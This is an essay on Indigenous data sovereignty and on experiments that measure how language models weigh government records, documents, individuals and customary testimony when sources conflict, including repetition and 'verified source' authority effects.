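Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples have authority over data about their communities, lands and resources. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, says this authority covers the data's whole life cycle, so training a model on a recorded story years later requires separate permission from recording it. *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* (Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues, 2026) argues that harvesting open data for AI violates free, prior and informed consent.

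Two Indigenous-led frameworks address who should control and benefit from data about a people. Under the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), the people described by the data should benefit from it as a group and decide how others use it. Those who work with the data should account for how they use it and put the people's rights and wellbeing first at every stage. The OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) put more weight on who holds the data. Neither framework binds AI companies in general. Vidanaarachchi and colleagues want regulators to write such principles into law.

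In Hill (2026), *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, the technologist Amber Craig compares the taking of Māori data to the taking of Māori land, which surveyors mapped before others took it. She also objects that companies take data out of the community, make money from it and then "sell it back to our own people" as answers about Māori knowledge and ancestry. At Papawai Marae, a communal meeting place, Craig and others are considering how to recover data about their land and water and host it on their own land.

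A community's control over its knowledge is a problem when facts are in dispute, because outsiders cannot check what it keeps closed. A community with a land claim, like a company with a lease, has reason to show only what helps it. The community still has the right to keep a ceremony private, but other people can give only limited weight to evidence they have not seen.

### When collecting more data helps

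The usual remedy for missing languages is more data. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation brought together Anthropic, Google, the OpenAI Foundation and dozens of other organisations to make AI more accessible in underrepresented languages, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026). This could be a clear improvement for a Javanese speaker who wants medical advice in Javanese.

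Vidanaarachchi and colleagues give a medical example that also supports wider data collection. An eye-screening tool trained only on data from Chinese clinics wrongly flagged disease in many Aboriginal patients, probably because it did not allow for differences in retinal pigment. The obvious way to correct it would be to use data from Aboriginal patients, given with their consent.

Collecting data on a language that was previously neglected can do further harm. Smart and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, warn that gathering data from formerly colonised peoples can repeat older forms of exploitation. They propose instead transferring skills and resources to researchers within the language communities, so that those communities can do the work on their own terms. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026), which discusses Indigenous digital activism in Mexico, goes further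 and treats deciding whether a language enters a model at all as a collective right. It also identifies a risk of fixing a living practice in one form. If a model learns one recorded version of a story that tellers vary, that version may become the standard one, much as a land register's simplified entry can displace the arrangements it left out.

UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organisation, proposed a middle course in October 2026, after a meeting it convened with Microsoft and The GovLab, a governance research group. As AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) describes the proposal, communities would set up "data commons", shared arrangements through which they decide who may use their linguistic and cultural data and on what conditions. A six-month programme is to train and mentor five or six Indigenous-led projects. The proposal binds no government or company, and AIthropology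 Lab notes that a technology company is taking part in a process where communities are supposed to set the terms.

Communities can also keep their material out of training and let a model use it only through retrieval. Vaughan and Woolagoodja tried a similar approach. They first used Claude to decipher Coate's handwriting and compare genealogies across sources, and report that this took hours instead of months. Then they told the model to answer questions about Wororra culture only from a chosen set of published research, verified archive material and records that the community had approved.

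The researchers found the answers well grounded but give no error rate, and they warn that general-purpose AI can mix up sources and present guesses as fact. Mistakes could matter because genealogies help determine who speaks for an area of land, and heritage records influence decisions on native title. Using a commercial model also means sending the material to an outside company. The researchers now plan a closed system that the community controls.

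### Teachers in Hawaiʻi as auditors

Controlling what goes into a model doesn't settle who checks what comes out. In four one-hour workshops in March 2025, Zhao, Cha and colleagues asked 22 teachers at two public elementary schools on Oʻahu what worried them about AI's answers and what kind of auditing tool they would want for finding faults in those answers (*Whose Knowledge Counts?*, 2026). Hawaiʻi requires its public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture, and 15 of the teachers already used AI in their work.

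Half the teachers had encountered biased answers themselves. One had seen ChatGPT confuse two traditional stories about Maui, one about finding the islands and one about the sun. Another said, "we know certain things happened but AI said it hadn't." Teachers also complained of superficial local detail, a Western slant on history and pictures that made Hawaiian culture look like something from the past. Not every error favoured outsiders, since AI-generated pictures of a Hawaiian classroom showed only Polynesian children, while one teacher said perhaps 30 per cent of the school's pupils were white.

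In the researchers' own example, ChatGPT was asked about Captain James Cook's relationship with Hawaiʻi. It described a welcome, growing tensions and a visit that "ended tragically" with Cook's death in 1779. This gentler account left out Cook's attempt to kidnap the ruling chief Kalaniʻōpuʻu and the diseases that the crew brought. Members of Cook's expedition wrote about the kidnapping attempt, so a lack of written sources cannot explain why ChatGPT omitted it.

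A group that included teachers in a Hawaiian-language immersion programme wanted a tool that would show the genealogy of a source, including who wrote it, who taught the author and who taught that teacher. One teacher explained that the question is always "who was their kumu?" (kumu means teacher). An ordinary citation would not be enough for the group, because practitioners interpret the same proverb or story differently and there is often no single correct version to check against. The teachers also would not accept a source just because it was written in Hawaiian, since they knew of Hawaiian-language newspapers whose views they rejected.

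Such a lineage could help with disputed facts as well as interpretation. If three accounts of a boundary all go back to one teacher, they amount to a single witness. But a lineage cannot show that the teacher was right, and building the tool would require a large body of sources that the community had checked. Some of the teachers were already afraid to put their materials online, where hostile readers might misuse them.

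Zhao and colleagues produced sketches and a design, not a working audit, so they report no error rate for any model. The teachers were volunteers, and each workshop opened with a talk that covered AI bias, which may have shaped what they noticed. The teachers also disagreed about what counts as a fault. Many found a maths problem about picking pineapples offensive because of plantations' role in the colonisation of Hawaiʻi, but some saw nothing wrong with it. One group had never heard of the carved bamboo stamp that an AI-generated picture got wrong.

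For this reason, Zhao and colleagues suggest giving more weight to auditors with deeper cultural knowledge and letting newcomers learn from them. The teachers broadly wanted the community to control the tool but disagreed on what that meant. The group with the immersion teachers favoured oversight by state education officials, such as the Office of Hawaiian Education. Another group wanted no government involvement, and a third wanted each school to run its own tool.

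## Experiments that set government sources against individuals

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) measured how strongly a claim's source influences 13 language models that anyone can download, from four families released in 2024 and 2025. The experiment comes closer than most to setting a state registry against a person, although the person in it has no particular reason to know the answer.

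### Invented facts from invented sources

Anything a model learned about a real ministry or village during training would affect its answers, so Schuster and colleagues used 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities from an earlier dataset. They altered one detail at a time, for example by moving a date of birth by up to a year or changing a person's eyes from blue to hazel. This produced 7,440 pairs of original and altered descriptions. Without source names, the models chose the altered version between 48.7 and 53.6 per cent of the time, so neither version was noticeably more believable.

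The researchers invented the sources too. They used four types: government agencies (such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights), newspapers (the Hearthview District Daily Sun), social media users (@GrantedMortal7505) and people (Matthew Chen). They drew each person's first name and surname at random from common American names.

In one trial, researchers show the model two tables about Sarah Kim, a small-business owner. Each table's heading names its source. One table gives her birth date as October 1986 and the other as August 1987, but they are otherwise identical. The model has to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers measure the probability it assigns to each letter. They used tables so that writing style would not give any source an advantage, and they presented every pair in both orders because many models favour a table because of its position.

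Their measure of source preference is a subtraction:

source preference = probability of answer A with sources named − probability of answer A without them

Suppose that a model gives answer A a probability of 48 per cent when neither table has a source, and 60 per cent when the researchers put the registry's name on table A and Matthew Chen's on table B. The source preference is the difference, 12 percentage points in the registry's favour. Subtracting the first figure removes any tendency to choose answer A regardless of the source. The researchers average the result over all the pairs, so a score of zero means that the names made no difference overall.

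### Government first, individuals last

All 13 models gave more weight to a table with any type of named source than to one marked "No source available". When two types of source disagreed, government agencies ranked above newspapers, and newspapers above persons and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. No model had circular preferences, such as ranking government above newspapers, newspapers above persons, and persons above government.

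The models also ranked the sources similarly, with a Kendall's W of 0.74 (0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings). The overall order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions, relabelled the answers or drew less attention to the sources, although under one rewording only nine models ranked both kinds of institution highest. In the version that drew least attention to sources, the table without a source had no label. Naming an institution still helped a table in almost all the models, but naming an individual had mixed effects.

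Apart from popularity, details about a source mattered less than its type. Every model tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. Most slightly favoured people with academic titles over those without, women over men, and older people over younger ones. Because the preference for older people was slight, an elder's age alone would do little to make a model favour what they say.

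When two unexplained tables disagree about a birthday, the best answer is arguably that nobody can tell. The researchers offered this as a third option, but seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 4 per cent, with or without source names. Some larger models gave it a much higher probability. With sources named, it was 55.9 per cent for Qwen2.5 14B and 41.5 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. With the third option available, 11 of the 13 models still ranked the four types of source in the same order as before, so the ranking is not just a result of forcing a choice.

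A model can rank sources consistently even when it only slightly prefers one to another. In a part of the study with published exact figures, Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, favoured a government agency over a social media user by an average of only 3.4 points, and over an unnamed source by 29.6 points.

Asking a model which of two sources is more credible is a poor substitute for this kind of test. When the researchers did this, the model's stated preference was usually in the same direction as its behaviour, but stronger. In 38 of 195 comparisons, however, it was in the opposite direction. A developer who asked a model about elders and land offices could therefore be misled about how it treats them as sources.

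### A second copy outweighs the registry

Repeating a contradictory claim is enough to reverse the models' preference for government sources. Schuster and colleagues gave the models one table from a government agency and two identical tables that contradicted it, each from a different social media user. Every model favoured the users' version, and the average score moved by 33.9 points. This might be a sensible response to a second source, so the researchers tried two variations. When they named both users at the top of a single table, the models still favoured the government's version, and the score moved by only 6.2 points. When they included one user's table twice, every model favoured that user's version, and the score moved by 30 points.

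The models gave little weight to a second user and a great deal to a second copy of the first account, which is almost the reverse of what they should have done. Suppose a witness's account is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. From even odds, one such witness raises the chance that the claim is true to 75 per cent, and a second independent witness raises it to 90 per cent. A second copy of the first account should leave it at 75 per cent, because the copy would exist whether or not the claim was true.

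*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) found the effect with longer texts on contested claims and questions, which is a useful check because invented tables might exaggerate it. Each prompt began with three pieces of evidence, and the experimenters added copies to make six. The copies shifted the models' judgements in all eight combinations of model and question set, by more than every margin the study had set for treating two results as equivalent.

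In a land dispute, the effect of repetition depends on who publishes more. If many newspapers copied a ministry's statement and a system retrieved the copies together, the statement would gain weight from the repetition as well as from the ministry's name. A well-organised campaign or a company with many websites could also outweigh an accurate register by repeating its claim.

The researchers told the 13 models to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition. This strengthened the models' original preferences, but only the largest Llama returned to its original ranking.

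Further training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original gave when it appeared once. A smaller part of the training, weighted 0.2 against 0.8, kept the copy close to the original on prompts without repetition. The training examples used only newspapers and people as sources, while the test used only government agencies and social media users. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, the training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2 per cent in contests between a government agency and an unnamed source. The model kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference for the agency.

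In contests between the government and social media users, however, the repair raised the preference for government from 3.4 to 9.1 points while cutting the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2. Whether the stronger preference is an improvement depends on how accurate the agency is. Schuster and colleagues do not claim to know how models should rank sources, and write that no ranking is perfect in every context.

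### Preferences that change with the subject

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that models can be more discriminating than a fixed ranking of sources. Such a ranking would be crude, since a land office may have a record of who registered a plot but none of who picked fruit on it. The study tested 12 models on real news outlets, academic journals and conferences, and online shops. In the controlled trials, the model compared two items that had the same meaning but different source names, and chose the one it judged better.

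The models chose the paper attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96 per cent of comparisons when the papers were about health, but in only 19 per cent when they were about computer vision. They chose the retailer Best Buy in 97 per cent of comparisons for electronics and 51 per cent for groceries. Their preferences among news outlets varied less by subject, perhaps because most outlets cover many subjects.

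So a model might prefer the land office's account of registration and the villagers' account of fruit, but the study cannot show this because it included neither government records nor private individuals. The models also judged which item was better by a measure of quality, such as journalistic standards, not which was true.

Although the models were sensitive to the subject, they still gave more weight to outlets' names than to articles' content. Khan and colleagues took 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side, and had models choose one article for each event. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names between articles, the choices followed the names to a considerable extent, so models could still choose a right-leaning article if it carried a left-leaning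 outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the imbalance and sometimes increased it.

The models did respond to instructions about what to look for. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest Amazon seller 48.4 per cent of the time without instructions and 70 per cent of the time when told to prioritise price. Asking a model to consider who saw an event might therefore work better than asking it not to favour officials, though nobody seems to have tried it.

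The origin of these preferences is unclear. Khan and colleagues counted how often ten large collections of training text mention each outlet together with the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News had a high count and a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high rankings. The volume of text that Waight and colleagues studied may explain how official wording gets into a model, but such counts do not explain which names the model favours. Larger models generally had stronger preferences than smaller ones, and two models built on the same base differed markedly after different later training.

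### Wrong answers from a "verified source"

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) used trivia questions with known answers, so a model could be wrong, which was not possible with Sarah Kim's made-up birthday. They first recorded which questions a model answered correctly. They then added a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source" and counted how many of its correct answers the model changed to the wrong one in the note.

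| Model | Wrong without the note (%) | Correct answers lost to the note (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4 | 87.5 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2 | 82.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2 | 82.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9 | 65.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1 | 44.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9 | 44.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1 | 0.6 |

Seven of the eight models lost between 45 and 88 per cent of their correct answers, while Gemini-3.1-Pro lost almost none. Gemini's rate excludes about 23 per cent of its responses, a larger share than for any other model, because the scoring program could not read them. But if Gemini had followed the note as often as the other models did, the effect would have been visible in the remaining 77 per cent. Deference to a label is therefore not inevitable in a capable model.

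In all five downloadable models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and the "verified source" changed the most. Official documents often carry strong wording like this, in stamps and certificates, but a neighbour's recollection rarely does.

These figures exaggerate the harm of following sources, because the test counts only questions that the model had already answered correctly. OLMo-3.1 was wrong on more than half the questions without help, so it might well gain from following a source that really had been verified. Kumar and Chopra accept that a fuller test would also measure how well models use correct sources. Still, the only evidence in the note was the word "verified", and GPT-5.4, which had been right about 92 per cent of the time, abandoned nearly half its correct answers in response.

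The same study compared the note with a user who claimed to be a domain expert and endorsed the same wrong answer. For GPT-5.4, the note raised the rate of wrong answers by 34.5 percentage points, while the user's endorsement lowered it by 3.1. For Grok-4.20, the note raised the rate by 79.6 points and the user's endorsement raised it by 0.8. Qwen3.5 and the two OLMo models responded to both.

Kumar and Chopra looked for the reason inside the models. A model converts a prompt into long lists of numbers called activations. They averaged the activations separately for prompts with and without the source's note, and treated the difference between the averages as the "direction" the note adds. They then subtracted this direction from the activations as the model answered. In three open models, this reduced agreement with the wrong source by 64 to 78 points. Subtracting the direction for the user's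 claim instead reduced it by at most 11 points.

Developers have worked to stop models from flattering their users, and these results suggest that a model can disagree with its user while still deferring to a document. This could matter in a land dispute. If a user pastes in an extract from the register and then describes what the family remembers, the model may treat the extract as a source and the family's memory as a user's opinion, which it has been trained not to simply accept. Kumar and Chopra did not test that case.

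### When authority matters less

By contrast, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, found that the prestige of the venue in an invented citation made almost no difference to models' error rates. They gave seven models true and false claims, each with a real citation, an invented one or none, and sorted the journals and other venues in the invented citations into four levels of prestige. Within each model, error rates varied by 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points across the levels and did not rise or fall steadily with prestige.

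Whether a claim had a citation at all mattered much more. Attaching an invented citation to a true claim raised every model's error rate by 3 to 22 points. On false claims, invented citations increased errors in the Gemma and Phi models but reduced them in the Llama, Claude and GPT models, perhaps by prompting more caution.

This seems to contradict Khan and colleagues, who found that the journal strongly influenced their models' choices. The difference probably comes from the design. Khan's models had to choose between two venues shown side by side, whereas Khurana and colleagues showed one citation at a time. A user who pastes in two conflicting accounts gives the model a comparison like the one in Khan's experiment. When a search returns only the land office's page, the model has nothing to compare it with, and the presence of a citation may matter more than the office's standing.

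An individual's opinion can also have more influence on a model's answer if the prompt states the person's qualifications. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested 11 models on exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, adding a hint that a person of a stated rank "thinks the answer is" a given option. Wrong hints generally reduced accuracy more as the rank rose. On one set of medical questions, a DeepSeek reasoning model's accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points when the wrong hint came from a first-year student and by 35.6 when it came from a board-certified physician. All the ranks were academic or professional, so the experiment did not test customary credentials such as "Traditional Owner" or "village headman".

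Models can also favour a person's statement over a recorded measurement. Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, set numerical readings from wearable sensors against users' statements about what they were doing. For example, a watch might indicate that its wearer was walking while the wearer claimed to be sitting at a desk. The sensor was right in each conflict, but four models followed the user between 88.8 and 100 per cent of the time on these activity tasks. The effect weakened when the readings were easier to interpret. Models may therefore favour a villager's plain statement over a page of survey coordinates, although a short register entry such as "state forest" is as easy to read as the villager's statement.

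A record that errs by omission is closer to the Sarawak case. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested how models judge whether a document is still current when given an amendment record with some links missing. Where a link was missing, the authoritative form of the record falsely stated that the document was "in force", and the models tended to follow it. The same paper points to an experiment in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer, and concludes that deference depends on the task and on the form of the signal.

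### A random name is not a witness

The "person" in Schuster and colleagues' experiment is only a name. Nothing in the prompt indicates that Matthew Chen has met Sarah Kim, let alone that he was there when she was born, whereas the registry's work involves dates of birth. With no other evidence, a careful human reader would also lean towards the registry.

How large a preference is justified depends on how reliable each source is, as two invented cases illustrate. Suppose that one of the two dates is right, neither is more likely beforehand, and the sources err independently. If the registry is right about 98 births in 100 and a casual acquaintance about 80, the registry's date has a 92 per cent chance of being right when they disagree. The model starts at 50 per cent, so its source preference ought to be about 42 points for the registry, far more than the 12 points in the earlier example.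 Now suppose that a careless registry is right about only 70 births in 100, and that the other source is a midwife who attended the birth and is right 95 times in 100. The registry's date then has an 11 per cent chance of being right, and the preference ought to be about 39 points in the midwife's favour. In this case, a 12-point preference for the registry would be a serious legibility bias.

The experiment could not tell these cases apart, because it gave no error rate for either source. It measured how models behave by default, when they are told only a source's type. That default could still do harm if a model kept to it after being told that the individual was an eyewitness, or that the office had never sent anyone to look. A different kind of experiment, with repeated forecasts, would be needed to test whether a model changes how much it relies on an informant who has built up a record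 of being right.

Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that people can find an individual more credible than an institution on some subjects. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but they warn that lobbyists can capture institutions and that institutions tend to reproduce a society's inequalities of race and gender. In such areas, they write, "individual marginalized voices can be more credible than the institutional view".

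The tables also leave out two other features of real testimony, one of which is its style. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) took 1,000 cases from a medical exam and had a model retell each in a clinical voice and in two patients' voices, one of which drew on family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Automatic checks looked for every original fact in each retelling, yet models answered the questions less accurately when the case was told in a patient's voice. This may be partly because the patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and only about half of them gave the patient's age as a number. An elder's account of a boundary is also likely to be a long story, while the register entry is a line in a table.

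The other missing feature is the speaker's identity. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), models played a game with two urns in which one can calculate exactly how far to believe a report. The experimenters varied only the description of the reporter. Any description made the models more likely to decline to assess the report. Telling the models to treat the descriptions as irrelevant made this worse, and they declined to assess most reports, including those from reporters without a description. The study suggests that words about identity trigger fairness rules that developers trained into the models. If so, introducing a witness as an elderly Iban woman might cause a model to set her evidence aside, leaving the register's entry unopposed.

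No published experiment appears to set an elder's or eyewitness's testimony against a state record. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) instead compares religious experts with scientific experts. A direct test would need the independent evidence that any test for legibility bias requires, and would also have to specify how the witness came to know the fact.

*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers the nearest substitute, a set of 541 cases about a user's personal affairs. In 227 of them, the sources, which include users' own reports and official records, contradict one another. The cases have no correct answer by design, so the test scores how well a model handles the conflict, not which source it believes. Two judge models gave the five tested models an average of about 12 points out of 20 on these 227 cases. Across the whole set, the models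 noticed conflicts more reliably than they asked for the information needed to resolve them. Yang and colleagues argue against a fixed ranking of sources, which would always favour the same one.

One of their cases sets writing against speech. A user wants to make an insurance claim for damaged equipment, but the written policy conflicts with an exception the user has only heard about. The suggested response is to keep the evidence or get the exception confirmed in writing. That is good advice when the insurer can be contacted, but no one can now get written confirmation from the people who were farming at Rumah Jeffery in 1951.

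## An experiment with a reliable forecaster who credits a river spirit

The tables about Sarah Kim did not show how often Matthew Chen is right. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Ruijia Guan of Stanford University gave six language models that kind of information about two invented villagers, then tested whether the models would extend one villager's good record to claims that nobody in the story could check.

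The village, Harrow, has about 300 people and lies beside a river. Each week two men, Oren and Teo, predict what the river will do, such as whether the ford will be too deep to cross on foot. Every Sunday the village writes down what the river did. The prompt contains the log for twenty weeks, in which one man is right 18 times and the other 10 times, no better than tossing a coin. Guan swapped the names between prompts, but for simplicity this section always calls the reliable man Oren.

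The model then reads a claim about what caused an event. There are eight events, each with a natural and a spiritual explanation. For example, a fever comes to Harrow every summer, and the claim is either that it starts in the goat pens on the east bank or that the spirits of the burial ground send it. Each prompt attributes the claim to Oren, to Teo or to nobody. The model rates how likely the claim is to be true, from 0 to 100. The prompts never reveal the real cause.

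To measure the effect of the record, Guan subtracted one rating from another:

source contrast = rating when Oren makes the claim − rating when Teo makes it

If a model gives the goat pens 60 when Oren blames them and 38 when Teo does, the contrast is 22 points. The contrast is zero if the record makes no difference.

### From river levels to goat pens

All six models gave new river forecasts more credit when they came from Oren, by 15.5 to 41.1 points. Five of them (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.5 27B) also gave Oren more credit on natural causes, by 18.2 to 30.3 points. On spiritual causes, the difference for these five was only −0.1 to 5.8 points. For Llama 3.3 70B, the record affected river forecasts and almost nothing else.

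A model may show only a small contrast on spiritual causes even if it took the record into account, because it found those claims unlikely to begin with. The models rated them between 0 and 7 when nobody endorsed them, and such low ratings need strong support to move far. Testimony that is four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false raises a chance of 50 per cent to 80, but a chance of 4 per cent only to about 14. Guan therefore repeated the comparison on a scale based on odds, and all six models still showed a larger contrast for natural causes. This check is imperfect because it treated every rating below 2 as 2.

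A second version of the experiment raised the models' starting ratings for spiritual claims. It told each model that it had lived in Harrow all its life and that, as everyone there knows, the river, the mill and the burial ground have their own spirits. The models now rated the spiritual claims between 26 and 63 when nobody endorsed them. In Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, Oren's record still raised ratings by 25 to 27 points for natural causes and only 5 to 9 for spiritual ones. DeepSeek showed a smaller gap in the same direction. The gap disappeared in Qwen, so Qwen's low starting ratings probably explain its original result. However, the instruction changed the model's role as well as the facts of the village, so the models may have been acting as believers.

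Declining to extend a forecasting record to claims about spirits seems reasonable, since knowing when a ford will flood is hardly evidence of knowing about spirits. DeepSeek was less consistent, rating real-world religious claims, such as that God answers prayer, 31.5 points higher when Oren endorsed them than when Teo did.

### The same record, credited to a spirit

The result closest to customary knowledge comes from adding one sentence about how Oren makes his forecasts. Depending on the version, he reads a marked post in the water every morning, relies on what the river spirit shows him, or relies on an intuitive sense of changing water levels. The log is the same in all three versions, and nothing in the prompt shows that the method works. The table gives the source contrasts for natural causes only.

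| Oren's stated method | Haiku | Sonnet | GPT-5 | DeepSeek | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 22.7 | 20.2 | 30.3 | 18.2 | 3.3 |
| Measuring post | 19.2 | 22.9 | 11.5 | 23.2 | 26.0 | −2.2 |
| Intuitive sense | 10.5 | 17.2 | 5.8 | 15.8 | 11.4 | −0.3 |
| River spirit | 14.3 | 7.9 | −4.7 | 5.2 | 14.1 | −13.1 |

Every model gave less weight to Oren's claims about natural causes when he credited the spirit than when he credited the post, by about 5 points in Haiku and 18 in DeepSeek. Crediting the spirit did almost nothing to increase trust in his claims about spiritual causes, where the contrast fell in five models and rose by 1.1 points in Qwen. In GPT-5 and Llama the contrast for natural causes was negative, meaning they rated a claim about goat pens or bad seed as less likely when it came from the man who had been right 18 times than from the man who had done no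 better than chance.

The intuitive sense serves as a control, because it is a natural method that nobody can check. Haiku and Qwen reduced their trust in Oren at least as much for intuition as for the spirit, so they may be penalising the lack of any way to check the method rather than its spiritual content. Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek penalised intuition only 35 to 41 per cent as much as the spirit, and seem to apply an additional penalty for the mention of a spirit. The intuition figures rest on one response per prompt, so small differences mean little.

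Even attributing Oren's forecasts to the measuring post reduced the contrast in four of the models, compared with saying nothing about his method. Perhaps this is because the post explains his success as a narrow skill, reading a water level, which has nothing to do with fevers.

Among villagers who take spirits to exist, the discount mostly shrank. Going by Guan's published figures for that version, crediting the spirit instead of the post lowered trust in Oren on natural causes by about 2 points in Haiku and 8 in Sonnet and DeepSeek, and made no difference in GPT-5. Qwen and Llama trusted him more when he credited the spirit. Sonnet was the only model to extend his record to spiritual causes specifically because he credited a spirit. Its contrast on those claims was 3.0 points when he credited the post and 14.4 when he credited the spirit, and the pattern held in all five of its repeated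 runs. The other models answered each prompt only once.

### Gurus, physicists and mysteries

Another of Guan's experiments counts against the explanation that the discount is simply deference to science. It borrows its design from Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*. They showed 10,195 people in 24 countries profound-sounding but meaningless statements, each attributed to a scientist or a spiritual guru. People in every country found the scientist more credible on average, by 0.70 points overall on a seven-point scale.

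Guan gave the statements to the six models, which answered once as themselves and once in the role of 301 of the original participants, making twelve comparisons. The models favoured the spiritual leader in ten of them and rated the two speakers almost equally in the other two, whereas the 301 participants themselves had favoured the scientist by 0.64 points. Guan then wrote equally meaningless statements in the vocabulary of physics. The spiritual leader's ratings fell in all twelve comparisons, and the models favoured the scientist in ten.

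The models seem to have judged whether the speaker suited the vocabulary. Guan introduced the scientist as a particle physicist, who has no special expertise in "faith and empathy", and the spiritual leader as an authority on world religions, who has none in entropy. The experiment used only two statements of each kind, so it can't show how general this pattern is, and the statements were nonsense, so they have no correct rating. If the pattern is general, it could help an elder who speaks about ceremony but harm one who describes a boundary in compass bearings.

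A further experiment adapts *Varieties of Ignorance* (2022), in which Telli Davoodi and Tania Lombrozo studied how people react when an expert can't explain something. A participant states a belief and then imagines that a trusted expert who shares it calls the explanation "a mystery". People's confidence fell by 0.61 points out of seven for religious beliefs and by more for scientific ones. When models played those same people, their confidence in scientific beliefs fell at least as much as people's did, but their confidence in religious beliefs barely fell. The models answering as themselves rated religious beliefs at only 2.1 to 3.4 from the start, so the result doesn't mean that they are religious.

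Guan suggests that this may come partly from developers' efforts to make models respectful about faith, or from religious writing in the training data that treats mystery as normal, but has not tested either idea. The models reproduced the participants' starting beliefs well but their reactions badly, so in the villager version of the Harrow experiment, a model playing a villager is poor evidence of how a real villager would judge Oren.

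### Is the discount a mistake?

How someone came to be right can legitimately affect how far we trust their record on other subjects. A man who copies his forecasts from a neighbour might have a perfect log and know nothing about rivers. Even four-year-olds distinguish people who were right on their own from people who had help, according to research that Guan cites. Oren's account of the spirit is also evidence of how he explains things he can't see, such as the source of a fever. If he explains hidden causes badly, a model should trust him less about them, however well he forecasts the river.

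Trusting a source further than its record justifies can lead to errors. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) trained models to work out from past exchanges which of the other AI agents was reliable. When the researchers made the reliable agent give wrong answers, the models' accuracy dropped sharply.

However, 18 correct forecasts out of 20 are still evidence of skill. Someone guessing would do that well only about once in 5,000 attempts, and those odds don't depend on whether Oren credits a spirit or a post. He might watch the clouds and the colour of the water without knowing how much he relies on them. The claims that lost credibility were also about natural causes. When a man who believes in spirits says that a blight came in on seed from the market, if anything his belief makes the claim more credible, because he might have been expected to blame a spirit.

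People may also describe a method misleadingly on purpose. The Nganyi, a clan in western Kenya, are known for forecasting the seasonal rains, and some of their neighbours believe they also make the rain. *Science of the Elders* (Onyango, Ouma and Ogallo, 2010) describes work with the clan's elders, who watch when trees shed their leaves, how insects and birds migrate, and where clouds gather on a hill. One elder, Obedi Osore, says that rain is close when the river water is warm. The paper concludes that the mysticism is a "secondary layer" over these observations. The Nganyi had encouraged it to win respect and to protect the knowledge they earn a living from. A listener who discounted their forecasts because of the talk of magic would be ignoring the observations behind them.

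There is only thin evidence that the Nganyi forecast accurately. Mongabay (2016) reports that researchers compared the elders' predictions with those from a weather station for two seasons and found both correct. If below-normal, normal and above-normal rain were equally likely, someone guessing would have a one-in-nine chance of being right both times. Kenyan meteorologists and the elders began to issue joint forecasts after what Guthiga and Newsham (2011), in *Meteorologists Meeting Rainmakers*, call "mutual scepticism". Onyango and colleagues say that the community found the joint forecasts accurate even when the meteorological department's own forecast disagreed, but this does not show how much the elders contributed.

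Guan's experiment can't show whether the discount is an error, because Harrow's fever has no true cause. The whole discount is a mistake if good forecasters who credit spirits are right about hidden natural causes as often as those who credit measurements, but a discount of about 15 points is justified if they are right 15 points less often. The negative contrasts in GPT-5 and Llama are the hardest to defend, since they are correct only if a proven forecaster who believes in spirits is a worse guide than someone with no demonstrated skill.

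Guan proposes a follow-up in which one villager builds a track record on natural causes and another on spiritual ones. This would show whether models' trust in a villager depends on what that villager's track record covers, and at least some of the claims about causes would have a right answer.

### Where the ford used to be

Most customary testimony in a land dispute concerns ordinary matters, such as who cleared a field or where a boundary ran. Usher (2000), in *Traditional Ecological Knowledge in Environmental Assessment and Management*, separates four things that Canadian policy had grouped together as traditional knowledge: facts about the environment, facts about how people have used it, values, and the cosmology through which a community organises what it knows. A review can check both kinds of fact in much the same way as a scientist's claims. It cannot check values in this way, although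 it can check that the community holds them. Usher had sat on an environmental assessment panel and knew Howard and Widdowson's objection that a secular process should not have to consider knowledge acquired from spiritual teachings.

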